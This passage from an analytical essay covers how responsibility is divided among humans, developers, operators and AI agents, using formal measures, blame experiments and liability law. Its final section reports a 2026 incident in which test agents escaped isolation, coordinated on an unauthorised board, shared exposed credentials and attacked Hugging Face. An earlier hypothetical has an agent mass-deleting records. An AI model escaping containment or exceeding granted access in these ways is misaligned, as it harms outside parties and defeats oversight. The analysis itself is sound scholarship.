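Suppose the inspector follows the alarm 99% of the time, so her contribution is 8%. One day she overrules a correct alarm and somebody is hurt. On another day she follows a mistaken alarm and somebody is hurt again. Her average contribution is 8% on both days, although the first accident was due to her own judgement and the second to the machine's error. A single accident also gives no probabilities for calculating entropy.

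*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) adds two measures for single events. One estimates the person's share of the information behind the decision. It compares what a rational person would believe from the machine's evidence alone, from their own evidence alone, and from both together. The person's share is large if the combined belief is much closer to the one based on their own evidence than to the one based on the machine's.

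The other measures how reasonable the action was, given what the person knew. Its formula is

e^(expected value of the chosen action − expected value of the best action),

so the best available action scores 1 and a much worse one scores close to 0.

In their example, a classifier reports a signal, such as a fault, and its report alone would make the probability of a signal 72%. The person's own reading strongly suggests otherwise and would make it 1%. Together they make it 8%, so the person's share of the information is 79%. A correct decision is worth 10, a false alarm −10 and a missed signal −20. The expected values are

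dismiss the report: 0.08 × (−20) + 0.92 × 10 = 7.6

accept the report: 0.08 × 10 + 0.92 × (−10) = −8.4.

The person dismisses the report, but there was a signal. Although they supplied most of the information and the result was bad, their decision was fully reasonable.

This helps with cases where someone ignored a warning that later proved correct. In 2011, the Swiss bank UBS lost over $2 billion through a trader's unauthorised dealing. An inquiry found that the bank had failed to act on a warning from its own systems, and its chief executive resigned. Douer and Meyer ask whether such resignations are justified, since many warning systems often give false alarms. Under their measure, the answer depends on how useful the warning was at the time.

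The reasonableness score has two weaknesses. First, it depends on the units. An action that is worse by 0.1 scores 0.90, but if we multiply all the payoffs by 100, as in changing pounds to pence, the same action scores almost zero. Second, it uses the payoffs the person assigns, so an operator who cares little about civilian deaths can score 1 for a reckless strike. A public standard for the payoffs would solve the second problem. The information share has a different limitation. It describes an ideal reasoner, so someone who ignored all the evidence and tossed a coin would get the same 79%.

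### Comparing the result with a person working alone

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, use a causal model to ask what would have happened without the machine. They consider an AI system that decides cases itself when it is confident and refers the rest to a person. Using the system is blameworthy to the extent that it makes errors more likely than if the person handled every case, and any savings reduce the blame.

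Qi and colleagues then classify each error as avoidable if the person working alone would have got that case right, and as inevitable otherwise. To test this, they simulated the diagnosis of pneumonia from chest X-rays, with a stronger neural network in place of the doctor and a weaker one as the AI system.

| Type of error | Responsible | Number of errors |
|---|---|---|
| **Avoidable** | the AI system and whoever designed its rule for referring cases | 73 |
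| **Inevitable, and the system did not refer the case** | the AI system and whoever designed the rule | 83 |
| **Inevitable, and the system referred the case** | the person | 2 |

Unlike the average contribution, this method gives a result for each X-ray. It also draws attention to the people who decided when the machine should refer a case. For example, a better referral rule would have prevented the 73 avoidable errors.

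Counting the 83 unreferred errors against the system is harder to justify, since the "doctor" would have made the same mistakes. Qi and colleagues admit that this may seem counterintuitive, but reply that a responsible AI system should always consider whether human help might reduce the risk. That is a sensible standard of conduct, and failing to meet it could count as taking an unacceptable risk. But the failure to refer them did not cause these particular errors, and combining the two kinds of failure in one total hides the difference.

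The person is treated more strangely, being held responsible only for errors that, by definition, they would also have made alone. Qi and colleagues describe these errors as beyond the abilities of both the human and the AI system. If responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise, this assignment is backwards.

The method would work better if it compared each decision with what a competent doctor would have decided, instead of the doctor on duty. A doctor who misread a referred X-ray would then be responsible if a competent colleague would have read it correctly, but not if any competent doctor would have made the same mistake. The present rules also assign no responsibility to a doctor who would have been right alone but accepts the machine's bad advice on a referred case. They classify the error as avoidable by referral, even though the case was referred, and hold only the AI system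 and the rule's designer responsible.

### Do people blame as the formulas do?

Psychologists have tested some of the formulas against people's judgements. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes an experiment by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which players in a group counted triangles and then rated each player's responsibility for the result. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility predicted the ratings better than either a simple but-for model or a model based on how far each player's count was from the right answer.

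That degree of responsibility depends only on the smallest number of changes that would have made someone decisive. *Finding fault* (Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2012) reports three experiments in which people were also sensitive to how many ways a member could have become decisive. Some team members were complements, who both had to succeed to contribute, and others were substitutes, only one of whom had to succeed. When the team lost, people put more blame on a member who had failed if a complement had succeeded than if a substitute had.

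To see why this is reasonable, suppose a team wins if Bea succeeds and at least one of Ann and Cal does too. Ann fails and the team loses. If Bea succeeded and Cal failed, the team would have won had Ann succeeded. If Bea failed and Cal succeeded, Ann's success would have mattered only if both their results had been reversed.

People also judge how critical a member is, meaning how much the group seems to depend on that person before anyone has acted. *Making a positive difference* (Gerstenberg, Lagnado and Zultan, 2023) shows that these judgements are closely linked to judgements of responsibility. The but-for test and Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility leave out criticality because both start from what everyone actually did.

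People depart further from the formulas when one member of the team is a machine. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad and colleagues (2018) asked people to judge fatal crashes involving cars with a main driver and a second driver who could intervene. Either driver could be a human or a machine. In some crashes, the main driver made a mistake and the second failed to correct it. Either driver could have prevented these deaths, so Chockler and Halpern's measure gives both a degree of responsibility of 1. But people consistently blamed the machine less than the human. They blamed the two drivers about equally when both were human or both were machines, so the order in which the drivers acted does not explain the difference.

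A driver's ability to avoid a crash also affects blame less than the formulas would suggest. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*, participants read about a crash and rated the responsibility of the driver, the car and its manufacturer from 0 to 100. They also rated whether the driver could have taken control successfully. They blamed the driver most, even though they recognised that automation had made the crash harder for the driver to prevent. Reduced ability to intervene would therefore probably do little to lessen the blame people place on an operator like the one in the Tempe crash.

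Other results do not show a bias against humans. *Who's to Blame?*, by Meier, Wylie and Laham, reports three studies with 628 participants in total, using stories about driving, medicine and military decisions. Participants blamed agents who violated a norm more than those who followed it, and the difference was similar for humans and machines. In the third study, blaming one agent more meant blaming the other less, whichever was the machine. This pattern is closer to the Shapley value, which divides a fixed total, than to Chockler and Halpern's measure, under which everyone can have a degree of 1.

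The disagreement may come from the roles in the stories. Meier and colleagues studied humans and machines that each acted autonomously, whereas people may expect a human in a shared car to supervise the machine. But earlier research was already inconsistent. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* cites one study in which people held an autonomous vehicle less responsible than a human driver for an equally severe accident, and another in which people judged a crash more harshly if automation had caused it.

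Supervision also affects judgements about the people behind the machine. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, participants judged supervisors more responsible, and more deserving of punishment, when the AI system or robot was supervised than when it was completely autonomous. They judged the other potentially liable parties more harshly on both measures when it was completely autonomous. Making a machine more autonomous therefore seems to shift blame among the people connected with it, as well as between them and the machine.

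### Whether blame data can show who ought to be blamed

The findings about complements and substitutes count against the claim that people assign responsibility by Chockler and Halpern's formula. Awad and colleagues' results count against any descriptive theory in which responsibility depends only on who could have prevented the harm. Neither result shows that the formula is wrong about who deserves blame.

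The data can arguably still serve as evidence about that. Formal theorists regularly appeal to intuitions about invented cases, such as the bodyguard with the antidote or Joan and the wedding. If a theorist's own reaction to a story counts as evidence, the reactions of several hundred other people seem to count too. A survey can also show that few people share an intuition that seemed obvious to specialists.

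The main difficulty is that "responsible" has several meanings. Someone who rates a driver's responsibility at 80 out of 100 may mean that the driver caused the crash, had a duty to watch the road, or deserves punishment. Participants who blamed drivers for crashes the drivers could hardly have avoided may have been inconsistent, or they may have thought that the drivers accepted a duty when they switched on the automation. These explanations have different implications for how blame should be assigned. Researchers could distinguish them by asking separately about cause, duty and punishment, and by varying whether the driver had been told how hard it is to take over.

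Public opinion can also matter to policy even when it is wrong. Where juries decide injury claims, surveys may help predict what manufacturers will have to pay. People are also less likely to accept rules that assign responsibility in ways they find arbitrary. These are reasons to find out what people think, and perhaps to explain unpopular rules better, but they do not show that public opinion is correct, since prejudice can influence juries and win public support as easily as sound judgement can.

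Copying these judgements into law could also encourage manufacturers to add human supervisors to protect themselves from blame. If courts blamed humans more than machines whenever both made mistakes, a supervisor would take much of the blame for accidents even if they prevented few of them and their contribution, on Douer and Meyer's measure, was close to zero.

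## Dividing responsibility among developer, operator, user and AI agent

Many AI agents involve a developer who trains the model and sets its limits, an operator who builds a service around it, and a user who gives it tasks. If the agent does damage, each of them may have had a chance to prevent it. The methods for dividing a group's responsibility assign each of them a share, but they can also assign a share to the agent, and somebody then has to decide how to handle the agent's share.

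### The deleted records

Suppose an operator sells a bookkeeping service built on a developer's AI agent. A firm's outside bookkeeper, the user, asks the agent to clear out duplicate entries. It deletes all the firm's records for the year, which cost €120,000 to reconstruct. Any of the following would have saved them:

- The developer builds in a filter that blocks mass deletions.
- The agent leaves the records alone.
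- The operator adds a step that asks the user to approve deletions, and the user checks what is on the list. Neither helps without the other.

The developer and the agent each pass the but-for and counterfactual tests. The operator and the user pass neither test alone, but together they form a minimal coalition that could have saved the records. All four pass the NESS test, because the missing filter, the agent's deletion and a failure by either the operator or the user were together enough to cause the loss. Ruling out blame for the agent leaves no responsibility gap, because the developer passes every test that the agent passes.

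To calculate Shapley shares, we give a coalition a value of 1 if it could have saved the records and 0 otherwise. The four parties can join in 24 orders. The developer raises the value from 0 to 1 in the six orders in which it joins first, and in the four in which it joins second, after the operator or the user. Its share is 10/24, or 5/12, and the agent's is the same. The operator raises the value only when it joins second, after the user. This happens in two orders, so the operator's share is 2/24, or 1/12, and so is the user's.

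The agent's share is €50,000, which it has no money to pay. If it also cannot bear blame, as Matthias and Sparrow assume, no one bears 5/12 of the responsibility.

One solution is to treat the agent as a mechanism and replace it with an equation, under which the records are deleted unless the filter blocks the deletion or the user is shown the list and stops it. The developer's share is then 2/3, and the operator and the user have 1/6 each. The agent had made the difference in ten orders. The developer now makes the difference in six of those, and the operator and the user in two each.

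Alternatively, we can keep the agent as a player and reassign its share afterwards. The table compares several ways of doing this.

| Treatment of the agent | Developer | Agent | Operator | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Keeps its share** | 5/12 | 5/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| **Counts as a mechanism** | 2/3 | – | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| **Share passes to the developer** | 5/6 | – | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| **Share passes to the operator** | 5/12 | – | 1/2 | 1/12 |
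| **Others divide its share equally** | 5/9 | – | 2/9 | 2/9 |
| **Others divide it in proportion to their own shares** | 5/7 | – | 1/7 | 1/7 |

The operator owes €10,000 if the developer takes over the agent's share and €60,000 if the operator takes it over, even though everyone acted the same way in both cases.

Even the principle that the operator answers for the agent can lead to two results. If we add the agent's share to the operator's, the user's share is 1/12. We could instead treat the operator and the agent as a single player, as one might treat a company and its employee. That player could have saved the records without the user's help, so the user's share falls to 0, and the developer and the operator have 1/2 each.

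### Who should answer for the agent

The most natural reason to hold a party responsible is its control over the agent. The developer trained the agent and can change how it behaves for every customer at once. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), law professor Anat Lior argues that leading AI companies are often in the best position to bear primary responsibility, but that companies hosting or deploying the models may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm.

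Reassigning the agent's share to the developer because the developer controls the agent risks counting that control twice, since the developer's own share already reflects its power to prevent the deletion. If the developer could also have trained the agent to be more careful, that would have been a second way to prevent a deletion that the filter alone would have prevented. This is a reason to prefer the mechanism's 2/3 for the developer to the 5/6 it has if it takes over the agent's share.

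If somebody had a form of control that the model leaves out, it is better to add it to the model. Suppose the operator could have refused to give the agent permission to delete anything. The operator could then have saved the records on its own, so the user's checking adds nothing to any coalition. If the agent is treated as a mechanism, the developer and the operator each have 1/2 of the responsibility. The operator has the same share as when it takes over the agent's, but now because of a choice it actually had.

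Profit is another possible basis. Someone who makes money from a risky activity should arguably pay for the damage it does, even if they were careful. This supports making the operator pay if it receives most of the income from the service. But the developer also earns something from each task, and the firm saves on bookkeeping, so the argument does not identify one party. It is also more about who should pay than who is to blame, since a charity that gave away a dangerous agent could be at fault without making any profit.

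Who was better placed to foresee a harm depends on which part of it was surprising. Suppose the agent wrongly deletes records once in 100,000 tasks, and the developer's customers give it 10 million tasks a year. The developer should expect about 100 such deletions a year. The operator sees far fewer tasks, but may be the only one who knows that this firm has no backup. The developer was therefore better placed to foresee the deletion, and the operator to foresee the size of the loss.

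The last common argument is that the party best able to insure against a loss should bear it. A large developer can spread the cost over millions of customers. But the firm might be able to insure its own records most cheaply, since it knows what they are worth, and the victim would then bear the loss. The ability to insure is also a poor reason for assigning blame, because an insurer can pay for a loss that was nobody's fault.

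The formal method cannot settle which of these arguments is right, because none of the Shapley axioms covers one player answering for another. Passing the agent's share to the operator alone does conflict with symmetry, because the operator and the user contribute equally to every coalition but end up with very different shares. This is an objection only if the two have the same standing. An operator's promise to supervise the agent would be a good reason to treat them differently, but the value function does not represent such a promise.

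### Percentages and joint liability

Courts have to divide losses like this one even without an agreed theory. In one system, the court assigns each party a percentage of the fault, and each pays only that percentage of the loss. If a court adopted the shares calculated by treating the agent as a mechanism, the firm would collect €80,000 from the developer and €20,000 each from the operator and the user. If the operator were bankrupt, the firm would not recover the operator's €20,000.

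Under joint and several liability, the firm could recover the whole €120,000 from the developer, and the developer would bear the loss if the operator was bankrupt. The parties' shares can be the same in both systems, but the risk that one of them cannot pay falls on different people. This is a reason to prefer joint liability when a small operator builds a dangerous service on a rich developer's model. However, joint liability can be hard on a developer with a tiny share, who may have to pay for everybody.

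The jury in Benavides v. Tesla divided responsibility by percentage. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using its Autopilot system. He dropped his phone, bent down to look for it and went through an intersection at about 62 mph. The car hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that in August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible, leaving 67% for the driver. The jury assigned no percentage to Autopilot itself, in effect treating it as a mechanism.

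Suppose either McGee or Tesla could have prevented the crash alone, McGee by watching the road and Tesla by designing a system that kept him watching. Chockler and Halpern's measure would then give each a degree of responsibility of 1, and the Shapley value would give each a share of 1/2. The jury's split can still be reasonable, because the jurors judged both how badly each had behaved and whether each could have prevented the crash.

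The damages do not closely follow the percentages. Tesla owes $19.5 million in compensatory damages to Benavides' estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, but also $200 million in punitive damages. More than four-fifths of the total is therefore meant to punish and deter, a purpose that no division of the loss captures. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* reports that McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

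Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* describes a July brief in which the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the judgment, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, which would be about $128 million on the sums above. Benavides' estate and Angulo replied that the jury had heard enough evidence that the driver was misled about Autopilot's safety and that defects contributed to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November 2026, Tesla was still asking the court to vacate the verdict, arguing that the driver's recklessness, and not any defect in the car, caused the collision (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ.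 To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

Under the but-for test, showing that McGee's recklessness caused the crash does not excuse Tesla, since two parties' failures can both be necessary for the same harm. Tesla would have to show that the crash would have happened even with a safer system. The but-for test does not determine whether the law should still treat a reckless driver as breaking the link between a defect and a death.

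### Dehez and Ferey on shared liability

In *How to share joint liability*, Dehez and Ferey (2013) use the Shapley value to divide a loss according to causation and degree of misconduct. The calculation starts from what they call potential damage. The working-paper version defines a group's potential damage as the value of the damage its members would have caused without the others.

In a variant of the example, the loss builds up in two stages and only the developer and the operator are at fault. The agent deletes the current records because there is no filter, which costs €60,000. The operator's nightly backup then copies the empty files over the archive, which costs another €60,000. The potential damage is €60,000 for the developer alone, €0 for the operator alone, and €120,000 for the two together.

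Under the ordinary Shapley value, the developer pays €90,000 and the operator pays €30,000. The developer pays all of the first loss, and they split the second equally because it would not have happened unless both had failed. A weighted Shapley value divides the second loss according to how badly each behaved. If the operator's failure was three times as bad, the operator pays €45,000 and the developer pays €15,000, which brings the developer's total for both losses to €75,000.

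Ferey and Dehez (2016) argue in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* that this matches the two steps recommended in the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law. A court first divides the loss by causation as far as it can, then divides the rest by responsibility. Ferey and Dehez call the games that represent such a series of wrongs sequential liability games.

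Dehez and Ferey also use the core, a concept from game theory, to define which judgments are acceptable. The core contains every division of the loss to which no group of wrongdoers can object. In the example with the backup, the developer must pay at least the €60,000 it would have caused alone, and the operator cannot owe more than the €60,000 it helped to add. Any split between those limits is acceptable. They show that weighted Shapley values give acceptable judgments, and that one can infer weights from an acceptable judgment. For example, if both failures were necessary for the Tesla crash, the jury's verdict corresponds to treating the driver's misconduct as about twice as bad as Tesla's.

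This correspondence suits losses that build up in sequence. It fails for the original deletion, even when the agent is treated as a mechanism. The operator can object to paying anything, because the missing filter and the user's failure to check would have caused the whole loss without the operator's contribution. The user can make the same objection by pointing to the operator. The only acceptable judgment is therefore that the developer pays everything, whereas under the Shapley value the operator and the user pay 1/6 each. The Shapley value seems fairer here, because the other judgment lets two careless people each escape payment by citing the other's carelessness, as happens with the two lorries under the but-for test.

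Economists have applied the approach to other joint wrongs. *Responsibility based allocation of cartel damages* (2023) considers companies that fixed prices together and must compensate their customers. It argues that a company's share of the damages should not depend, for instance, on whether one measures sales in tonnes or kilograms. The Shapley value of a suitable game is the only method that meets this and the paper's other requirements. A court would still have to estimate the damage that each group of companies would have done without the rest, which is difficult.

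### Strict liability in the European Union

Under strict product liability, a victim can claim compensation if a product was defective and the defect caused the damage, without having to prove that anyone was careless. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), extends this to software. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026.

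The firm in the example could not claim under the Directive, because only natural persons can claim and the Directive excludes data used for professional purposes. But suppose a photo app built on the same agent deletes a private customer's family pictures. The operator is liable as the maker of the app, and the developer is probably liable too, as the maker of a defective component. She can recover her full loss from either of them, and neither can limit its liability to her by contract. A third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce what she can recover, though her own carelessness may.

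The Directive therefore settles the question that the Shapley value left open, by treating whatever the agent did as the behaviour of a product and making the manufacturers responsible for it. Matthias's point that nobody can predict what a learning machine will do has little force here. A manufacturer can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under its control, but that would be difficult to argue for a missing deletion filter. Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it was defective.

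Victims also get help with proof. A court presumes that a product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as required, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may only need to show that a defect was likely. The defendant may rebut each presumption. The presumptions matter for AI agents because the company usually holds the logs needed to find out what went wrong.

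Liability still depends partly on the choices each company made. A component maker is not liable if the defect was due to the design of the larger product. For example, if the operator's design switched off a filter the developer had supplied, the developer could escape liability, but the operator would remain liable. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, also counts as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity is exempt, which fits the view that people who profit from a risk should pay for it.

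A company that has compensated the victim can seek a contribution from the other, but the European Union leaves the division to national law. A judge who wanted to use the Shapley value would have to decide how to model the customer. If the customer would never have checked the list of deletions, the operator's approval step would have been useless, and the developer's share is 1. If she would certainly have checked it, either company could have saved the pictures, and each has a share of 1/2. If the judge keeps her as a player and divides the loss between the companies in proportion to their shares of 2/3 and 1/6, the developer pays 4/5 and the operator 1/5.

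EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* (2022) reproduces the original proposal's justification that liability without fault is "the sole means" of fairly apportioning the risks of modern technology. This claim is too strong, because compulsory insurance or a compensation fund could also spread those risks. Strict liability lets victims recover compensation without reconstructing a long record of who did what. But a verdict gives little information about blame, because a careful manufacturer and a reckless one can owe the same compensation.

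### Duties before anything goes wrong

The EU's AI Act assigns forward responsibility. For systems it classes as high-risk, providers must manage risks and design the system so that it can record events and people can oversee it. Deployers, the organisations that use the systems, must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversight and monitor how the system works. A deployer that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it can take on the provider's duties.

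These are duties in the ordinary sense, unlike forward responsibility as Baier and colleagues define it. The Act can therefore give an operator a duty even if fulfilling it would not have been enough on its own to prevent the harm.

The Act does not translate those duties into percentage shares of responsibility. A bookkeeping agent would probably not be high-risk, but a system that ranks job applicants would be. For high-risk systems, the duties may affect compensation through the Product Liability Directive, under which a court presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. This link is limited because the Directive does not cover many of the harms that concern the AI Act, such as unfair rejection for a job.

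### California's rule against blaming the machine

California's AB 316 bars civil defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law does not specify who should take the agent's share of responsibility. The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) announced the law in October 2025.

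FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* still lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of any other person or entity. In the case of the deleted records, the developer could not avoid liability by saying that the agent chose to delete them. It could still argue that the operator gave the agent too much access, and the operator could reply that the filter was missing.

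Under AB 316, a developer therefore cannot reduce what it pays by relying on the first row of the earlier table, in which the agent keeps 5/12 of the responsibility. The law does not choose among the other rows. It also does not create strict liability, since a defendant who could not have foreseen the harm may still have a defence. Its main effect is to stop anyone in the chain from blaming the AI agent, the only participant that cannot pay.

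### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to work on hacking exercises in isolation, but many found ways to communicate and reach the internet. METR, a research institute that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an unauthorised board and that roughly 700 of them directly attacked Hugging Face (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026).

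Most of the 700 agents probably fail the but-for test, because the breach would likely have happened without any one of them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that read the message board, judged the attack unethical and declined to take part, and the breach went ahead without them. A possible exception is the agent that found publicly exposed Hugging Face credentials on 10 July and shared them with the rest, since others used them to get further. But with so many agents looking for a way in, another might have found the same credentials a few hours later.

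No single agent passes the counterfactual test either, since none could have stopped all the others. OpenAI passes both tests. Whatever its agents did, it could have prevented the breach by not starting the evaluation from which they attacked.

The Shapley value gives a less stable answer if the agents count as players, because it depends on how many of them the attack needed, which nobody knows. Suppose it needed 50 of the 700. OpenAI could then have prevented it alone, while the agents could have prevented it only if at least 651 had refused. OpenAI's share is 651/701, or about 93%, and each agent's is about 0.01%. If the attack had needed all 700, any one agent could have prevented it by refusing, and OpenAI's share would be the same as each agent's, 1/701. This implies that a company could reduce its responsibility by running more agents, as long as each was necessary, which would be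 absurd.

That problem disappears once the agents' shares pass to somebody else. OpenAI built the models, ran them and set their tasks, so it was developer, operator and user at once. The shares therefore go to OpenAI whether the reason is control, profit, foresight or ability to insure, and the hard choice in the case of the deleted records does not arise. Treating the agents as a mechanism also leaves OpenAI with all the responsibility, at least in a model with no other human players. Other people may still have contributed, such as the account holders who left working credentials exposed.

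How blameworthy OpenAI was depends on what it could have expected and what it would have had to give up to act. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. The people who led the response to a related security problem on 5 July did not understand the significance of this, and the evaluations resumed after repairs were made. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed several such signs and failed to act on them.

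Some people in the company therefore had the relevant knowledge, but not everyone who needed it did. If we pool what OpenAI's staff knew, as Baier and colleagues do, they could have prevented the breach as a coalition. Under Gladyshev and colleagues' stricter rule about knowledge, the same staff might not be responsible as a mere coalition. That would be a poor excuse for a company, because an organised group can set up procedures for passing on warnings and can be blameworthy for failing to do so.

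Further precautions seem to have been a modest burden compared with the risk. OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of many of its models, but not in these evaluations. It says its August monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. In a later test, using the instructions and software that surround its public models reduced the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. Under Friedenberg and Halpern's measure, OpenAI would be highly blameworthy if it had reason to expect such improvements in July. But these figures come from tests after the event, so they do not show what the company believed at the time.

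An American court may have to consider the case. On 29 September 2026, the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in California. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint cites AB 316 and claims that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents". OpenAI says the suit is completely without merit. Hugging Face is not a party. LASST wants an order barring unauthorised access to computers, not damages, and the court could grant that order without dividing responsibility into shares.

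AB 316 would prevent OpenAI from arguing that the agents acted by themselves, but it does not prove that anyone at the company had a guilty state of mind. As Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, LASST alleges that employees or officers caused the access knowingly or through wilful blindness. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also requires intent, and law firms cited in Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026) said that no court had considered how to establish intent when an AI program, rather than a person, causes an intrusion. Some of the agents wrote that their actions were probably unauthorised. If only people can have the required intent, those messages matter mainly as evidence of what OpenAI's staff would have seen had they been reading them.
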